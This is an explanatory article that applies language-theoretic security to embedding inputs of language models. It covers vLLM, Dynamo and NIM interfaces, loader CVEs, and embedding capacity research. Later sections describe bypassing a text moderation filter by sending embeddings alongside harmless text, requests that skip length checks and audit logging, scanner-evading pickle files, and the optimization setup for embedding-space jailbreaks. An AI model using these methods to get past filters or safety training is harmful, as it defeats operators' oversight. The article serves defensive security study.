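# Can continuous embedding inputs to language models be validated like parsed input?

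## What does it mean to validate an input, and what is an embedding?

Input validation means checking data from outside a program before the program acts on it. For example, a web form might reject a date of birth in the future, and a mail server might drop a message with a malformed header. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of computer security research that provides a theory of input validation. LangSec researchers hold that a program should define the inputs it accepts as a formal language, in the mathematical sense, and reject any input outside that language before doing anything else.

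Large language models compute on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so each piece of text must first be converted into one. An *embedding* is the vector that the model's first layer receives at one input position. Some systems let clients skip the conversion and send their own vectors, and others derive vectors from images, sound or long documents. LangSec's advice requires inputs to have a grammar, which embeddings lack. The open question is whether something else could serve the purpose of a grammar, and how well it would withstand someone trying to bypass it.

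### Valid input as a formal language

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An alphabet is a finite, non-empty set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings, whether or not they mean anything. A recognizer takes a string and either accepts or rejects it, and the language it recognizes is the set of strings it accepts.

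Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) applied this vocabulary to software flaws in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. In their account, the parts of a system that handle input act together as a recognizer, though usually nobody designed them as one. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), Momot, Bratus and colleagues described a common result, "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter input checks through the code that does the real work, so the program has already acted on part of a bad message by the time a check fails. They reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and estimated that 35 would not have arisen had the library followed LangSec's rules. This is a retrospective judgement by advocates of the method, so the exact share deserves some caution, but most of the flaws were in how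 the library read input, and few were in its cryptography.

The remedy, in a slogan from LangSec, is "Full Recognition Before Processing". One component checks the whole input against the definition, and the rest of the program sees only what passes. Sassaman and colleagues ask three things of that component:

- It is *sound* if it accepts only strings in the language.
- It is *complete* if it accepts every string in the language.
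- It *terminates* if it reaches a verdict on every string, valid or not.

Soundness protects the code behind the recognizer, and completeness protects legitimate users. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a recognizer can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

How hard it is to have all three depends on the language. The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into classes by expressive power, and each class matches a type of machine just powerful enough to recognize its languages. *Regular* languages need only a machine with a fixed number of states. *Context-free* languages allow nesting, as with balanced brackets, and also need a stack; in the *deterministic* ones, the machine has at most one possible move at each step. *Context-sensitive* languages need working memory that grows with the input. *Recursively enumerable* languages need a full Turing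 machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. That machine may run forever on a string outside the language, so in general no recognizer for this class is guaranteed to terminate. No general algorithm can tell whether two grammars define the same language once they go beyond the deterministic context-free class, which is much lower in the hierarchy.

Sassaman and colleagues draw two design principles from these limits. The first is minimal computational power: an input language should be no more complex than the job requires, and its parser no more powerful than the language requires, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the parser gains whatever computing power the parser has. The second is that components exchanging messages need equivalent parsers. The researchers also propose that a system cannot be secure in practice if its valid inputs can't be parsed simply. This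 thesis, which they draw from experience with network protocols and file formats and do not offer as a theorem, is the part of LangSec most relevant to embeddings.

When the second principle fails, two components interpret the same input differently, which is called a *parser differential*. In a case described by Sassaman and colleagues, a certificate authority, which vouches for the names of websites, received a request for a name made up of www.paypal.com, a null byte and then a domain belonging to the attacker. The authority read the null byte as an ordinary character and signed a certificate for the full name. Some browsers read the null byte as the end of the name and so accepted the certificate as PayPal's. Ali and Smith note in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that such faults are hard to find because each component may look free of bugs when tested alone.

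LangSec authors use the term *weird machine* for the machinery an attacker gains when bad input drives a program into states its designers never planned for. The attacker strings those states together into a computation. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens et al., 2019) defines the idea precisely by comparing a source program with the compiled program that runs. An exploit is an attack on the compiled program that produces a behaviour nothing could have produced in the source language, and the weird machine is the collection of all such behaviours. In the paper's example, the source program reads a whole number and returns the record of the user with that number. The compiled version pastes text into a database query. If the text is "0 OR true", the database returns the entire table of users, which no whole number could have made it do.

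### A length-prefixed message

A small format shows what recognition buys. Suppose a program receives names over a network. Each message consists of one byte holding a number *n*, followed by exactly *n* bytes, each of them a lowercase letter, followed by nothing. The language is the set

L = { n b₁b₂…bₙ : 0 ≤ n ≤ 255, and every bᵢ is one of a, …, z }.

The recognizer reads the first byte and rejects if there is none. It then reads *n* more bytes and rejects if the message ends early or any of them is not a letter. If bytes remain after that, it rejects; otherwise it accepts. It needs at most 257 reading steps, so it always terminates.

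| Message | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, c, a, t | accept | Three letters announced, three present |
| 5, c, a, t | reject | The message ends two letters early |
| 2, c, a, t | reject | One byte is left over |
| 3, c, null byte, t | reject | The null byte is not a letter |
| 0 | accept | The definition allows an empty name |

The code behind the recognizer can now reserve *n* bytes of memory and copy *n* bytes into it without further checks. The name contains no null byte that another component might treat as its end, and there are no stray bytes that a neighbouring program might read as a new message. The last row shows a limit. If empty names cause trouble later, the fault lies in the definition, which even a perfect recognizer would enforce.

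OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, disclosed in 2014, is an example of the table's second row. A client could send a short payload but declare a longer length, and OpenSSL, instead of rejecting the message, sent back whatever was next to the payload in memory. Momot and colleagues class this as permissive processing of invalid input.

Length fields also pose a theoretical problem because, according to Sassaman and colleagues, a grammar in which the value of one element determines the structure of another is at least context-sensitive. The one-byte version is an exception, since its limit of 255 letters makes the language finite, and a machine with enough states can recognize it. It still carries a practical risk. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) note that damage to a length field will probably cause a program to misread everything after it, and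 they advise designers to avoid such fields.

The recognizer cannot determine whether "cat" is the sender's real name, or whether this is the right time to send a name. The 2011 report assigns such questions to a separate stage, which decides whether a well-formed message is also a legitimate next step for the program. A trusted party can still send a malformed message, so, as the 2012 article puts it, "authentication is no substitution for recognition".

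### From text to vectors

The steps from text to embedding are easiest to follow in a small model such as OpenAI's GPT-2. It dates from 2019 and is obsolete, but its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, and current language models follow broadly the same steps with larger dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2 converts the sentence "The cat sat" into embeddings as follows.

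1. A program called the tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, the symbols of the model's fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. This sentence gives three, "The", " cat" and " sat", where the space belongs to the word after it. The tokenizer replaces each with its number in the vocabulary: 464, 3797 and 3332.
2. Each number selects a row of the *embedding table*, a fixed list with one vector per token. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, about 38.6 million numbers in all. The three selected rows, stacked, form a matrix X with 3 rows and 768 columns.
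3. GPT-2 adds to each row another vector of 768 numbers that marks its position in the sentence. Many newer models bring in position later, inside the layers.
4. The first transformer layer rescales the rows and multiplies them by three learned matrices of 768 by 768, giving three new matrices Q, K and V, each again 3 by 768. It splits these into 12 groups of 64 columns. Within each group it computes softmax(QKᵀ/√64)V, where the softmax turns a 3-by-3 grid of scores into weights that determine how much each position draws on itself and on the positions before it. A further small network then processes each row.

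The layer outputs another 3 by 768 matrix, which goes to the next of the model's 12 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final row into 50,257 probabilities, one for each token that might come next.

The token numbers are used only to select rows from the table, so the model doesn't need them after step 2. Software can therefore skip the tokenizer and the table and give the model a 3 by 768 matrix from another source, and the arithmetic runs the same way. Vectors supplied this way may be *prompt embeddings*, which a client sends to a server in place of text. They may form a *soft prompt*, a sequence of embeddings that is found by optimization and need not match any tokens. Or they may come from an *encoder*, a network that turns an image, a sound or a long text into embeddings for the language model.

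In LangSec's terms, skipping the first two steps removes a guarantee about the first layer's input. GPT-2's tokenizer is a poor filter, since it works on bytes and can split any string into tokens, but it still ensures that every position holds one of 50,257 known vectors. Choosing one of these takes fewer than 16 bits, while freely choosing 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes 12,288 bits. Training used only vectors from the table, so everything the model learned depended on this guarantee, although nobody wrote it down as a precondition and nothing in the layers enforces it.

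Formal language theory applies to embeddings even though there are infinitely many real numbers, because a computer stores each vector as a finite string of bits. A server can parse the file that carries the vector as strictly as the length-prefixed name, checking its encoding, size, shape and number type. This *container check* is a recognizer in the full sense. Decidability is no obstacle either, since any finite set of bit strings has a recognizer that terminates. The difficulty is defining which vectors are valid. In the name format, the rule about letters and lengths follows from the program's next step, copying *n* bytes. A language model's next step is a computation over millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a comparable rule for which of the 2^12,288 possible bit patterns it can safely receive.

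Paykin and colleagues' definition of weird machines carries over surprisingly well to embedding inputs. If token sequences are the source language and vector sequences are the compiled one, an exploit is a vector sequence that makes the model behave in a way no text could. Some vectors may only achieve what a cleverly worded prompt would also achieve, so they are not exploits under this definition. A server that replaced every vector with one from the embedding table would not stop those prompts.

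### What LangSec authors have asked of AI

So far LangSec's work on AI has concerned symbols. In 2025 von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, argued that two features of language model software are LangSec problems. One is structured output, where the model must reply in a data format that another program can parse. The other is the tool call, a reply that causes the surrounding software to run something, such as a database query. Maitai, a company that hosts and routes models, told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and about 33% tool calls. The danger they describe is mostly in the software that handles the model's output. An attacker words an input so that the model produces a malformed object, which then exploits a carelessly written parser on the server. They knew of only one earlier LangSec study of language models, a framework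 for testing model performance with generated and mutated inputs. They do not discuss vectors as input.

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language for messages between software agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents add new vocabulary. O'Connor proved the parser sound and complete in Lean, which checks each step of a proof by computer, so the parser accepts exactly the messages in the grammar. The paper also places the input of language model agents in the recursively enumerable class, where validation is undecidable. That classification applies to the whole pipeline, including tools that may run arbitrary code. A single transformer pass over an input of limited length always finishes after a predictable amount of arithmetic, so undecidability is a problem for agents with tools but does not explain why embeddings are hard to validate.

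The field's annual workshop in May 2026 included a panel on the question "Can LangSec help AI?" The paper in the published programme (LangSec, 2026) that comes closest to the internals of machine learning is by Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas. They compared three parsers for pickle, a Python format that developers often use to save models, and found 14 new discrepancies. Four of these could get malicious files past security scanners like those on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models. The discrepancies are classic parser differentials, and they concern the file format that holds a model's numbers, not the numbers themselves.

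*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a security evaluation of deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, wanted to apply ordinary input sanitization but found that validity is "ill-defined for many systems and applications". A driverless car should disregard a road sign that someone has projected onto a wall, and a voice assistant should reject a recording of its owner. People can easily understand these rules, but no simple test on pixels or sound waves can express them. Training another model to check the inputs does not remove the difficulty, because that model is likely to have the same weakness to crafted inputs as the model it guards. The systems in the study predate today's language models, but embeddings present the same problem because the checker receives only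 numbers and has to apply a rule about what they represent.

### Three attackers

Whether a check is any good depends on whom it has to stop. Three attackers cover the cases that matter for embeddings.

The *text-and-image attacker* sends only ordinary text and images, and the system's own tokenizer or encoder produces every vector. If the attacker sends only text, every vector is a row of the embedding table. Images allow more, because an encoder can produce embeddings that match no token. The attacker is still limited to the *encoder range*, the set of all embeddings that the encoder can produce from some input.

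The *vector attacker* sends embeddings directly and chooses every number in them, but knows the model only through its replies.

The *white-box attacker* sends embeddings and also knows the model's weights. Because a neural network is a differentiable function, anyone with the weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each number in the input to make a chosen output more likely. Evtimov and colleagues note that this remains the most efficient way to construct hostile inputs, and that attackers without the weights need many more queries to approximate the same information. They conclude that publishing a model's architecture and weights enables strictly stronger attacks. If a server runs an openly published model and accepts vectors from its clients, anyone who can send a vector can also download the weights, so its defenders should plan for a white-box attacker.

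## Where do language models accept vectors, and what do servers check today?

Several kinds of software now accept vectors, so an attacker has places to send them. These channels differ mostly in who chooses the numbers in the vectors.

| Channel | What reaches the model | Who chooses the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embeddings | A matrix in place of a text prompt | The client |
| Precomputed media embeddings | Vectors that an encoder would normally make from an image, video or sound | The client |
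| Shared soft prompts | A downloaded file of vectors trained for one task | Whoever trained the file |
| Compressed contexts | A few vectors that stand for a long text | A compressor network, working on text that a stranger may have written |
| Client-side privacy transforms | Embeddings of the user's text, altered to hide the wording | The client's own software or proxy |
| States passed between models | Hidden states or caches from another model | The sending model, or whoever controls its machine |

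Prompt embeddings give the client the most control. The main software that accepts them is vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on one's own servers. Two NVIDIA products, NIM and Dynamo, pass them on to vLLM. NIM packages a model with its serving software, and Dynamo coordinates models spread over many machines. Amazon supports prompt embeddings in Neuron, the software for its own AI chips. According to AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, the scheduler treats a request that contains them like any other.

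vLLM's users can also send image, video and audio embeddings that they have computed themselves. The shape given in vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* is the number of items, by the feature size, by the hidden size, which is the length of one embedding. A client who does this is no longer confined to the encoder range, so the text-and-image attacker becomes a vector attacker. vLLM puts these inputs behind a flag of their own. Dynamo goes further and, according to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, rejects all media, ordinary images included, unless the operator has switched them on.

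The same kind of vector also travels between parts of an operator's system. In the set-up described in NVIDIA's *Embedding Cache*, one Dynamo worker runs the encoder and sends the output to a second worker, which runs the language model and stores the output in case the same image is sent again. Outside clients can influence these vectors only through an image, but an intruder on the internal network could set them to any values.

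A soft prompt is usually a small file that developers can share like a whole model. The person who downloads one has no text to read and must trust whoever trained it. Compressed contexts are closer to images, because a document's author can affect the vectors only through the compressor, unless the system also accepts contexts that someone else has already compressed.

States passed between models can bypass the first layer, so a check on first-layer embeddings would miss them. A language model keeps a cache of the keys and values (the rows of K and V in the GPT-2 example) that each layer has computed for earlier positions. Dynamo can move this cache from the machine that reads a prompt to the machine that writes the answer, as NVIDIA's *Reference Guide* for running vLLM under Dynamo describes. Researchers have also built groups of agents that pass each other caches or hidden states instead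 of text.

### What vLLM and NIM accept

vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes two interfaces. In the Completions API, the client sends a single prompt for the model to continue. vLLM adds nothing to the embeddings, so the client must include everything the model expects, from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to the markers that show who is speaking. An operator who relies on a system prompt to restrain the model therefore can't count on it here.

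In the Chat Completions API, a conversation consists of messages, each with a role such as system or user. A client can put embeddings in any message, including the system message, and mix them with text. vLLM lays out the conversation with placeholder tokens, then replaces the placeholders with the client's vectors.

The client is supposed to send only the content of a message, without role markers. vLLM's developers warn that embedding a whole formatted conversation would apply the format twice and give the model incorrect input, but they mention no check that would reject it. Putting role markers in a user's text is a familiar kind of injection, since the markers show where the user's data ends. A server can strip them from text because each marker is a known token. In a matrix of embeddings, it could look for rows that exactly match a marker's embedding, but a slightly altered copy would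 not match and might still work as a marker.

vLLM leaves prompt embeddings off by default, and its developers tell operators to enable them only for trusted users, because a wrong shape may crash the engine. This advice is fairly recent. The documentation for version 0.11.0, vLLM's *Prompt Embeds*, had no such warning at this point, while the same page for 0.13.0 did.

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, part of the documentation for NIM, calls embeddings "a secure alternative to traditional text prompts", meaning that they protect the user's words. A proxy between the client and the server turns text into embeddings and forwards only those, so the inference server never receives the text. How much a transform hides has to be measured, but the simplest one, which looks up each token's row in the model's embedding table, hides nothing from anyone who has that table. NVIDIA's own example for NIM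 uses this lookup to send a question about the capital of France.

Other uses on NVIDIA's list for NIM include cached embeddings, multi-stage pipelines, and vectors from embedding models specialized for a particular field. The last use matters most for validation because a server that accepted only rows of the model's own table would be easy to build but incomplete in LangSec's sense: it would reject inputs that NVIDIA advertises as legitimate.

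### Ten random vectors

According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo 0.9.1, the front end checks the encoding and size of the data. A worker then decodes the data into a tensor (an array of numbers) and passes it to vLLM, which skips the embedding table and starts at the first transformer layer.

The quick-start example on this page sends a 10 by 4096 matrix of random numbers, instead of embedded text, to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At 4 bytes each, the 40,960 numbers take up 163,840 bytes. PyTorch, the library that saves the file, adds a small amount of metadata. Base64, which writes every three bytes as four printable characters, brings the total to a little over 218,000 characters.

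| Documented requirement | The random example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid base64 | Encoded with Python's standard function | Pass |
| 100 bytes to 10 MB once decoded | 163,840 bytes plus the description | Pass |
| A PyTorch tensor | Saved with PyTorch | Pass |
| Two or three dimensions | Two: 10 by 4096 | Pass |
| Last dimension equal to the model's hidden size | 4,096 for both | Pass |
| 32-bit numbers (recommended) | 32-bit numbers | Pass |

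Dynamo counts rows to work out usage, so it would report this noise as 10 prompt tokens.

The size limits have little to do with content. One embedding for this model takes 16,384 bytes, so the lower limit rejects only files too small to hold a prompt, and the upper limit allows roughly 600 positions. The check on the last dimension may not be a check in LangSec's sense. NVIDIA lists the resulting error as "size of tensor must match", which is PyTorch's usual wording when it tries to combine arrays of unequal size. If the error does come from PyTorch, the server detects the mismatch only after processing has begun.

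Dynamo's documented checks have not become stricter in later versions. According to NVIDIA's current reference guide, the feature is still off by default and still takes PyTorch tensors in base64. Messages between Dynamo's components have a limit of 15 MB, enough for a 10 MB tensor after encoding. The guide no longer gives the size range, and it mentions no test of the values.

vLLM has published the source code of its own loading function, which shows what such a check does in practice:

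1. It refuses the request if the operator has not enabled prompt embeddings.
2. It decodes the base64 strictly, so a stray character causes an error. A lenient decoder would drop the character and carry on.
3. It loads the file in PyTorch's restricted mode, which blocks most of the Python code that a saved file could otherwise run.
4. It accepts three number types, one of 32 bits and two of 16.
5. It turns an array of three dimensions into one of two if the first dimension has size one, and otherwise rejects it.

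The fifth step is a small case of canonicalization because it turns two ways of writing the same prompt into one. The function checks the number type and the final number of dimensions with assertions, which Python skips in optimized mode. It doesn't compare the last dimension with the model's hidden size or check the values themselves, so it would accept a matrix of infinities.

The documented shape can also differ from the shape the code expects. In a forum post, *Issue: Unable to pass precomputed image embeddings to vLLM*, a user asked whether the parser expected a different format for several images than the documented one, and the reply confirmed an extra constraint. The user's test embeddings were random numbers, and the reported error concerned only their number of dimensions.

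### One request, three interpretations

A Completions request has one field for text and another for embeddings, and a client can fill in both. The three products have different rules for this case.

| Software | Documented rule when both fields contain data |
|---|---|
| Dynamo 0.9.1 | Use the embeddings and ignore the text |
| NIM | The two cannot be used together |
| vLLM | Answer both, with the embeddings first |

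If an operator puts a moderation filter in front of Dynamo, and the filter reads the text field, a client can send a harmless question as text and something else as embeddings. The filter approves the question, but the model receives the embeddings instead. This is a parser differential like the one in the PayPal certificate, with the filter as the certificate authority and the model as the browser.

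Dynamo's current reference guide no longer includes the precedence rule, but newer code still follows it. When a Completions request includes embeddings, the *dynamo-llm 1.3.0-dev.1* source on Docs.rs leaves the list of token IDs empty and never passes the text to the tokenizer. The request also skips the front end's check against the model's maximum prompt length, because that check uses the token count. In the same file, the chat handler creates a record for Dynamo's optional audit log, but the Completions handler, the one that accepts embeddings, does not.

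This code contains two milder differentials that don't involve embeddings. A request can include token IDs alongside its text so that Dynamo doesn't have to repeat work a router has already done. Dynamo then uses the IDs and ignores the text. Dynamo also deletes null bytes from text before tokenizing it, so a filter that checks the original field reads a slightly different string than the tokenizer does. An operator can fix both by having the filter decode token IDs back into text and run after the null bytes are removed. An embedding that matches no token can't be decoded this way.

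NVIDIA tells NIM clients to send an empty string as the text when they use embeddings. This keeps the two fields from disagreeing, but a text filter will normally approve an empty string. The operator has to configure the filter to treat such a request as unchecked rather than empty. Usage figures may not show the input either, since NIM may report zero prompt tokens for a request made of embeddings.

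### How vLLM's loader failed

vLLM's developers have repaired the container check several times since November 2025. The trouble appears to begin with a change that widened the accepted format. An ordinary, or dense, tensor lists every number. A sparse tensor lists only the numbers other than zero, each with its position, and takes less space when most of the numbers are zero. In August 2025 a contributor to vLLM, qthequartermasterman (2025), proposed to *Add support for loading prompt embeds tensors serialized on unavailable devices and sparse tensors*. Embeddings take up more memory than token numbers, and sparse files could make them faster to send. The maintainers merged the change a day later.

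The change came with a test that loaded many different tensors and confirmed that their values arrived intact. In LangSec's terms, this tests completeness but not soundness. Testing soundness would require malformed tensors that the loader should reject.

To expand a sparse tensor, the software reserves memory for the declared shape and writes each number at its listed position. If a position lies outside the shape, the software writes the number into memory that belongs to something else. As with Heartbleed, one part of the message contradicts another and the program doesn't check for this. The check only has to compare each position with the shape. PyTorch includes it but leaves it off by default for speed.

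The result was a vulnerability with the public identifier CVE-2025-62164. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, its record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 loaded clients' tensors without sufficient validation. A crafted tensor could crash the server and potentially run code on it. The record does not mention the August 2025 change, but that change introduced the sparse-to-dense conversion where the memory error occurs.

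Version 0.11.1 turned prompt embeddings off by default, which protected operators who did not need the feature but did not fix the underlying fault. Operators who turned the feature on were still exposed, even if they had read in November 2025 that 0.11.1 patched the flaw. For this reason, vLLM's January 2026 advisory, listed in the OSV database as *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), called the fix "not sufficient". The remaining fault later received a separate record, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which covers all versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0.

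GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) describes a second flaw from November 2025, which let a client crash vLLM by sending a media embedding with the right number of dimensions but the wrong sizes. For example, a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers can process a 10 by 4096 matrix but not a 10 by 5 matrix, though both have two dimensions. The crash was possible even on models not meant to accept such inputs, and the flaw dated back to version 0.5.5, the first to support image embeddings. The developers fixed it in 0.11.1 with the same patch they used for the sparse tensors. The current documentation still warns that a wrong shape may crash the engine, so operators should not assume that vLLM now fully checks shapes.

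By 2026 the loader turned on PyTorch's check for sparse tensors before reading each tensor, then restored the previous setting. But that setting applies to the whole running program, and vLLM had moved decoding to a pool of threads so that one tensor would not hold up everything else. A single chat request can contain several sets of embeddings, so one thread could turn the check off while another still needed it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), published in August 2026, an invalid tensor could get past the check in this way from version 0.20.2rc0 until the fix in 0.26.0. The advisory's title in OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes the earlier repair as incomplete. Dynamo adopted vLLM 0.26.0 in version 1.4.0, according to NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.4.0*.

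These are ordinary parsing faults, and LangSec explains each of them. The loader accepted a more complex format than prompts needed, violating the principle of minimal computational power. It checked part of the shape and left the rest to the arithmetic code, as in shotgun parsing. The August 2026 fault is the most instructive because the check itself was correct. Its result should have depended only on the input, as any recognizer's should, but it also depended on what the server was doing at that moment.

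### The pickle inside the file

The file format adds its own risk. When PyTorch saves a tensor, it writes part of the file in pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Loading pickle data means running the instructions in it, which can call other Python code, so vLLM uses PyTorch's restricted mode.

Pickle has no official specification, so the three parsers included with Python together serve as its definition. Two of them load pickle files, and the third only lists a file's instructions. For the comparison mentioned earlier, Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, first had to write a grammar by studying the code of all three. Their tool uses the grammar to generate valid pickle programs, by default with up to 20 instructions before the final stop. It runs each program through the parsers and reports when one raises an error that the others don't, or when their internal storage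 differs at the end.

The differences matter because security scanners such as Picklescan and ModelScan depend on the parser that only lists instructions. An attacker can write a file that makes this parser fail but loads normally elsewhere, and the scanner may then give no warning. The four most serious of Applegate and Kellas's 14 discrepancies allow this kind of bypass. The Python developers had released six fixes when the paper was published. There may be more discrepancies, because the tool does not look for them in malformed files and, like any tool that generates tests, cannot prove that none remain.

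Restricted loading is safer, but for whole models it is incomplete, meaning that it rejects some valid files. According to *PickleBall* (2025), 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and 15% of those would not load under restrictive policies. Prompt embeddings are easier to restrict, since a prompt is a single array of numbers and needs none of pickle's flexibility.

### A container that is easy to check

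A server could avoid most of these faults with a much smaller format. Suppose that it serves only Llama 3.1 8B, allows at most 640 positions, and accepts numbers only in bfloat16, a common 16-bit type. A message is then the bare numbers, one row after another, with no header. The language is

L = { x₁x₂…x₄₀₉₆ₙ : 1 ≤ n ≤ 640, and every xᵢ is a finite bfloat16 number }.

Each row takes 8,192 bytes. The recognizer rejects a message if its length is zero, is not a multiple of 8,192 or exceeds 640 rows, and then rejects it if any number is infinite or undefined. The format has no listed positions that could fall outside the array, no declared shape that could differ from the data's and no instructions to run. It also has no length field, which Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to avoid. The recognizer accepts all valid messages and no others, and it always terminates. The drawbacks are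 modest. Clients with 32-bit numbers must round them first, and nobody can save bandwidth with sparse files.

NVIDIA's ten random vectors, rounded to 16 bits, belong to this language, as do ten rows from the embedding table and any matrix of the right size that an attacker computes from the model's weights. A message of ten rows contains 655,360 bits, and the rule against infinite and undefined values removes the equivalent of only about 231 of them. By comparison, ten tokens of text carry about 170 bits, because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256. The recognizer's checks are sufficient for the code that reserves memory and copies the rows, but they give no information about what the model will do when its transformer layers compute on those rows.

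## How much can one vector make a model do?

A message that passes the container check can hold almost any numbers, and these give the sender some control over the model. Under LangSec's principle of minimal computational power, that control is a privilege, and a service should grant only as much as its job requires. The number of bits in the message limits how much control is possible, and experiments show how much a sender can use.

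### From bits to tokens

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, derived the limit from storage alone. A vector of *d* numbers at *b* bits each holds *d* × *b* bits. A token from a vocabulary of |V| symbols carries at most log₂|V| bits. The number of tokens L that one vector can determine is therefore bounded by

L ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|.

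The smallest Llama 3.2 model has embeddings of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256. With 16-bit numbers the calculation is:

- One vector holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits.
- One token carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits.
- The vector can determine at most 32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B has embeddings twice as long, so its limit is 65,536 bits, or about 3,862 tokens. A model would reach this limit only if every bit pattern produced a different output, but in practice many neighbouring vectors produce the same one.

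### Reading text back out

Kuratov and colleagues placed a single vector in front of a text and adjusted it, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model predicted the text. They trained a separate vector for each text. From one vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of 1,568 tokens from old books with at least 99% of the tokens correct. It did equally well on fan fiction published after the model's release, so memorized training data alone does not explain the result. With random words, the maximum was 792 tokens.

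These token counts overstate the vector's contribution, since a language model can predict much of ordinary prose without it. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it removed about 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words. These figures are close even though the book passages were twice as long, which suggests a limit on how many bits the model can use from one vector. The larger figure is about 7% of the bits the vector stores, but nearly 300 times what one token can carry. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

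The 1,568-token result depends on *teacher forcing*, a generous test in which the experimenter supplies the correct text so far before each prediction, so a mistake cannot spoil the next prediction. In normal use, a model continues from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B this way, using vectors made by the original method. In one experiment, the model got 40% of the tokens right on average, with some passages nearly perfect and others almost entirely wrong. In another, it got 0.4% right, because it missed the first two tokens every time and never recovered.

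Their own method starts with a vector that produces only the first token, then extends the target one token at a time, starting each search from the previous solution. It stops when it can no longer reproduce the whole target within a fixed amount of computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector made the model reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without error in free generation. Another run with different settings averaged 1,064 tokens, and modified versions of the search reached about 1,700 and 1,800. These figures are best read as lower bounds on what a determined sender could achieve.

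Capacity also depends on the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues got 512 tokens from Qwen3-4B and 774 from Qwen3-8B. An operator who moves to a larger model may therefore give clients more control per vector, even if the input rules stay the same.

### Control without meaning

Tarasov and colleagues found that very different vectors can make a model reproduce the same page of text, so such a vector is not a compressed version of the page. When they started from the same point and changed only the optimizer's learning rate, they reached vectors that worked equally well but were far apart and nearly orthogonal. Blocking one of these vectors would not block the others.

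They also tested whether the model could use the vector's content for anything else. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with the vector in front of the original text. A vector that only restated the text should have made little difference, but accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings, and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions. Guessing would score 25% on both. On MMLU, a general knowledge test for which the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero.

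A random vector in the same position left the MMLU score nearly unchanged, so the damage came from what the optimizer had put into the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues stopped the first several layers from attending to the vector, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. They conclude that the vector steers the model toward one output without carrying meaning that the model can reuse.

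A server may not be able to validate a suspicious vector by running the model on it and checking the output. The output might be harmless even if the vector disrupts how the model handles the rest of the prompt.

Making a model recite a passage is not by itself an exploit in Paykin and colleagues' sense, since a long text prompt can do the same. But the vector makes the request much harder to detect, because a text filter has no text to check and Dynamo would report one prompt token.

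### The attack as an optimization problem

An attacker usually wants an answer that the model's safety training teaches it to refuse. Getting one is called a jailbreak. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, proposed looking for one directly among embeddings, and developed the idea further in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024). Let *e* be the embeddings of a request, *v* the vectors that the attacker adds, F the model, and *y* the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. The attacker's problem is

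minimize L(F(e, v), y) over all v,

where the loss L is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The target can be just an opening because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. A universal version of the attack minimizes the average loss over many requests, so that the same vectors work for all of them. The attacker is free to choose any values for *v*, however far they are from the embedding table.

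A company that trains a soft prompt for customer service solves the same kind of problem with a different *y*. Its vectors have the same format as the attacker's.

An attacker who can only send text has the same goal but must choose a row of the embedding table at each position and cannot move gradually from one row to the next. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best token prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This worst-case result doesn't rule out successful text attacks or prove that the corresponding problem for vectors is easy.

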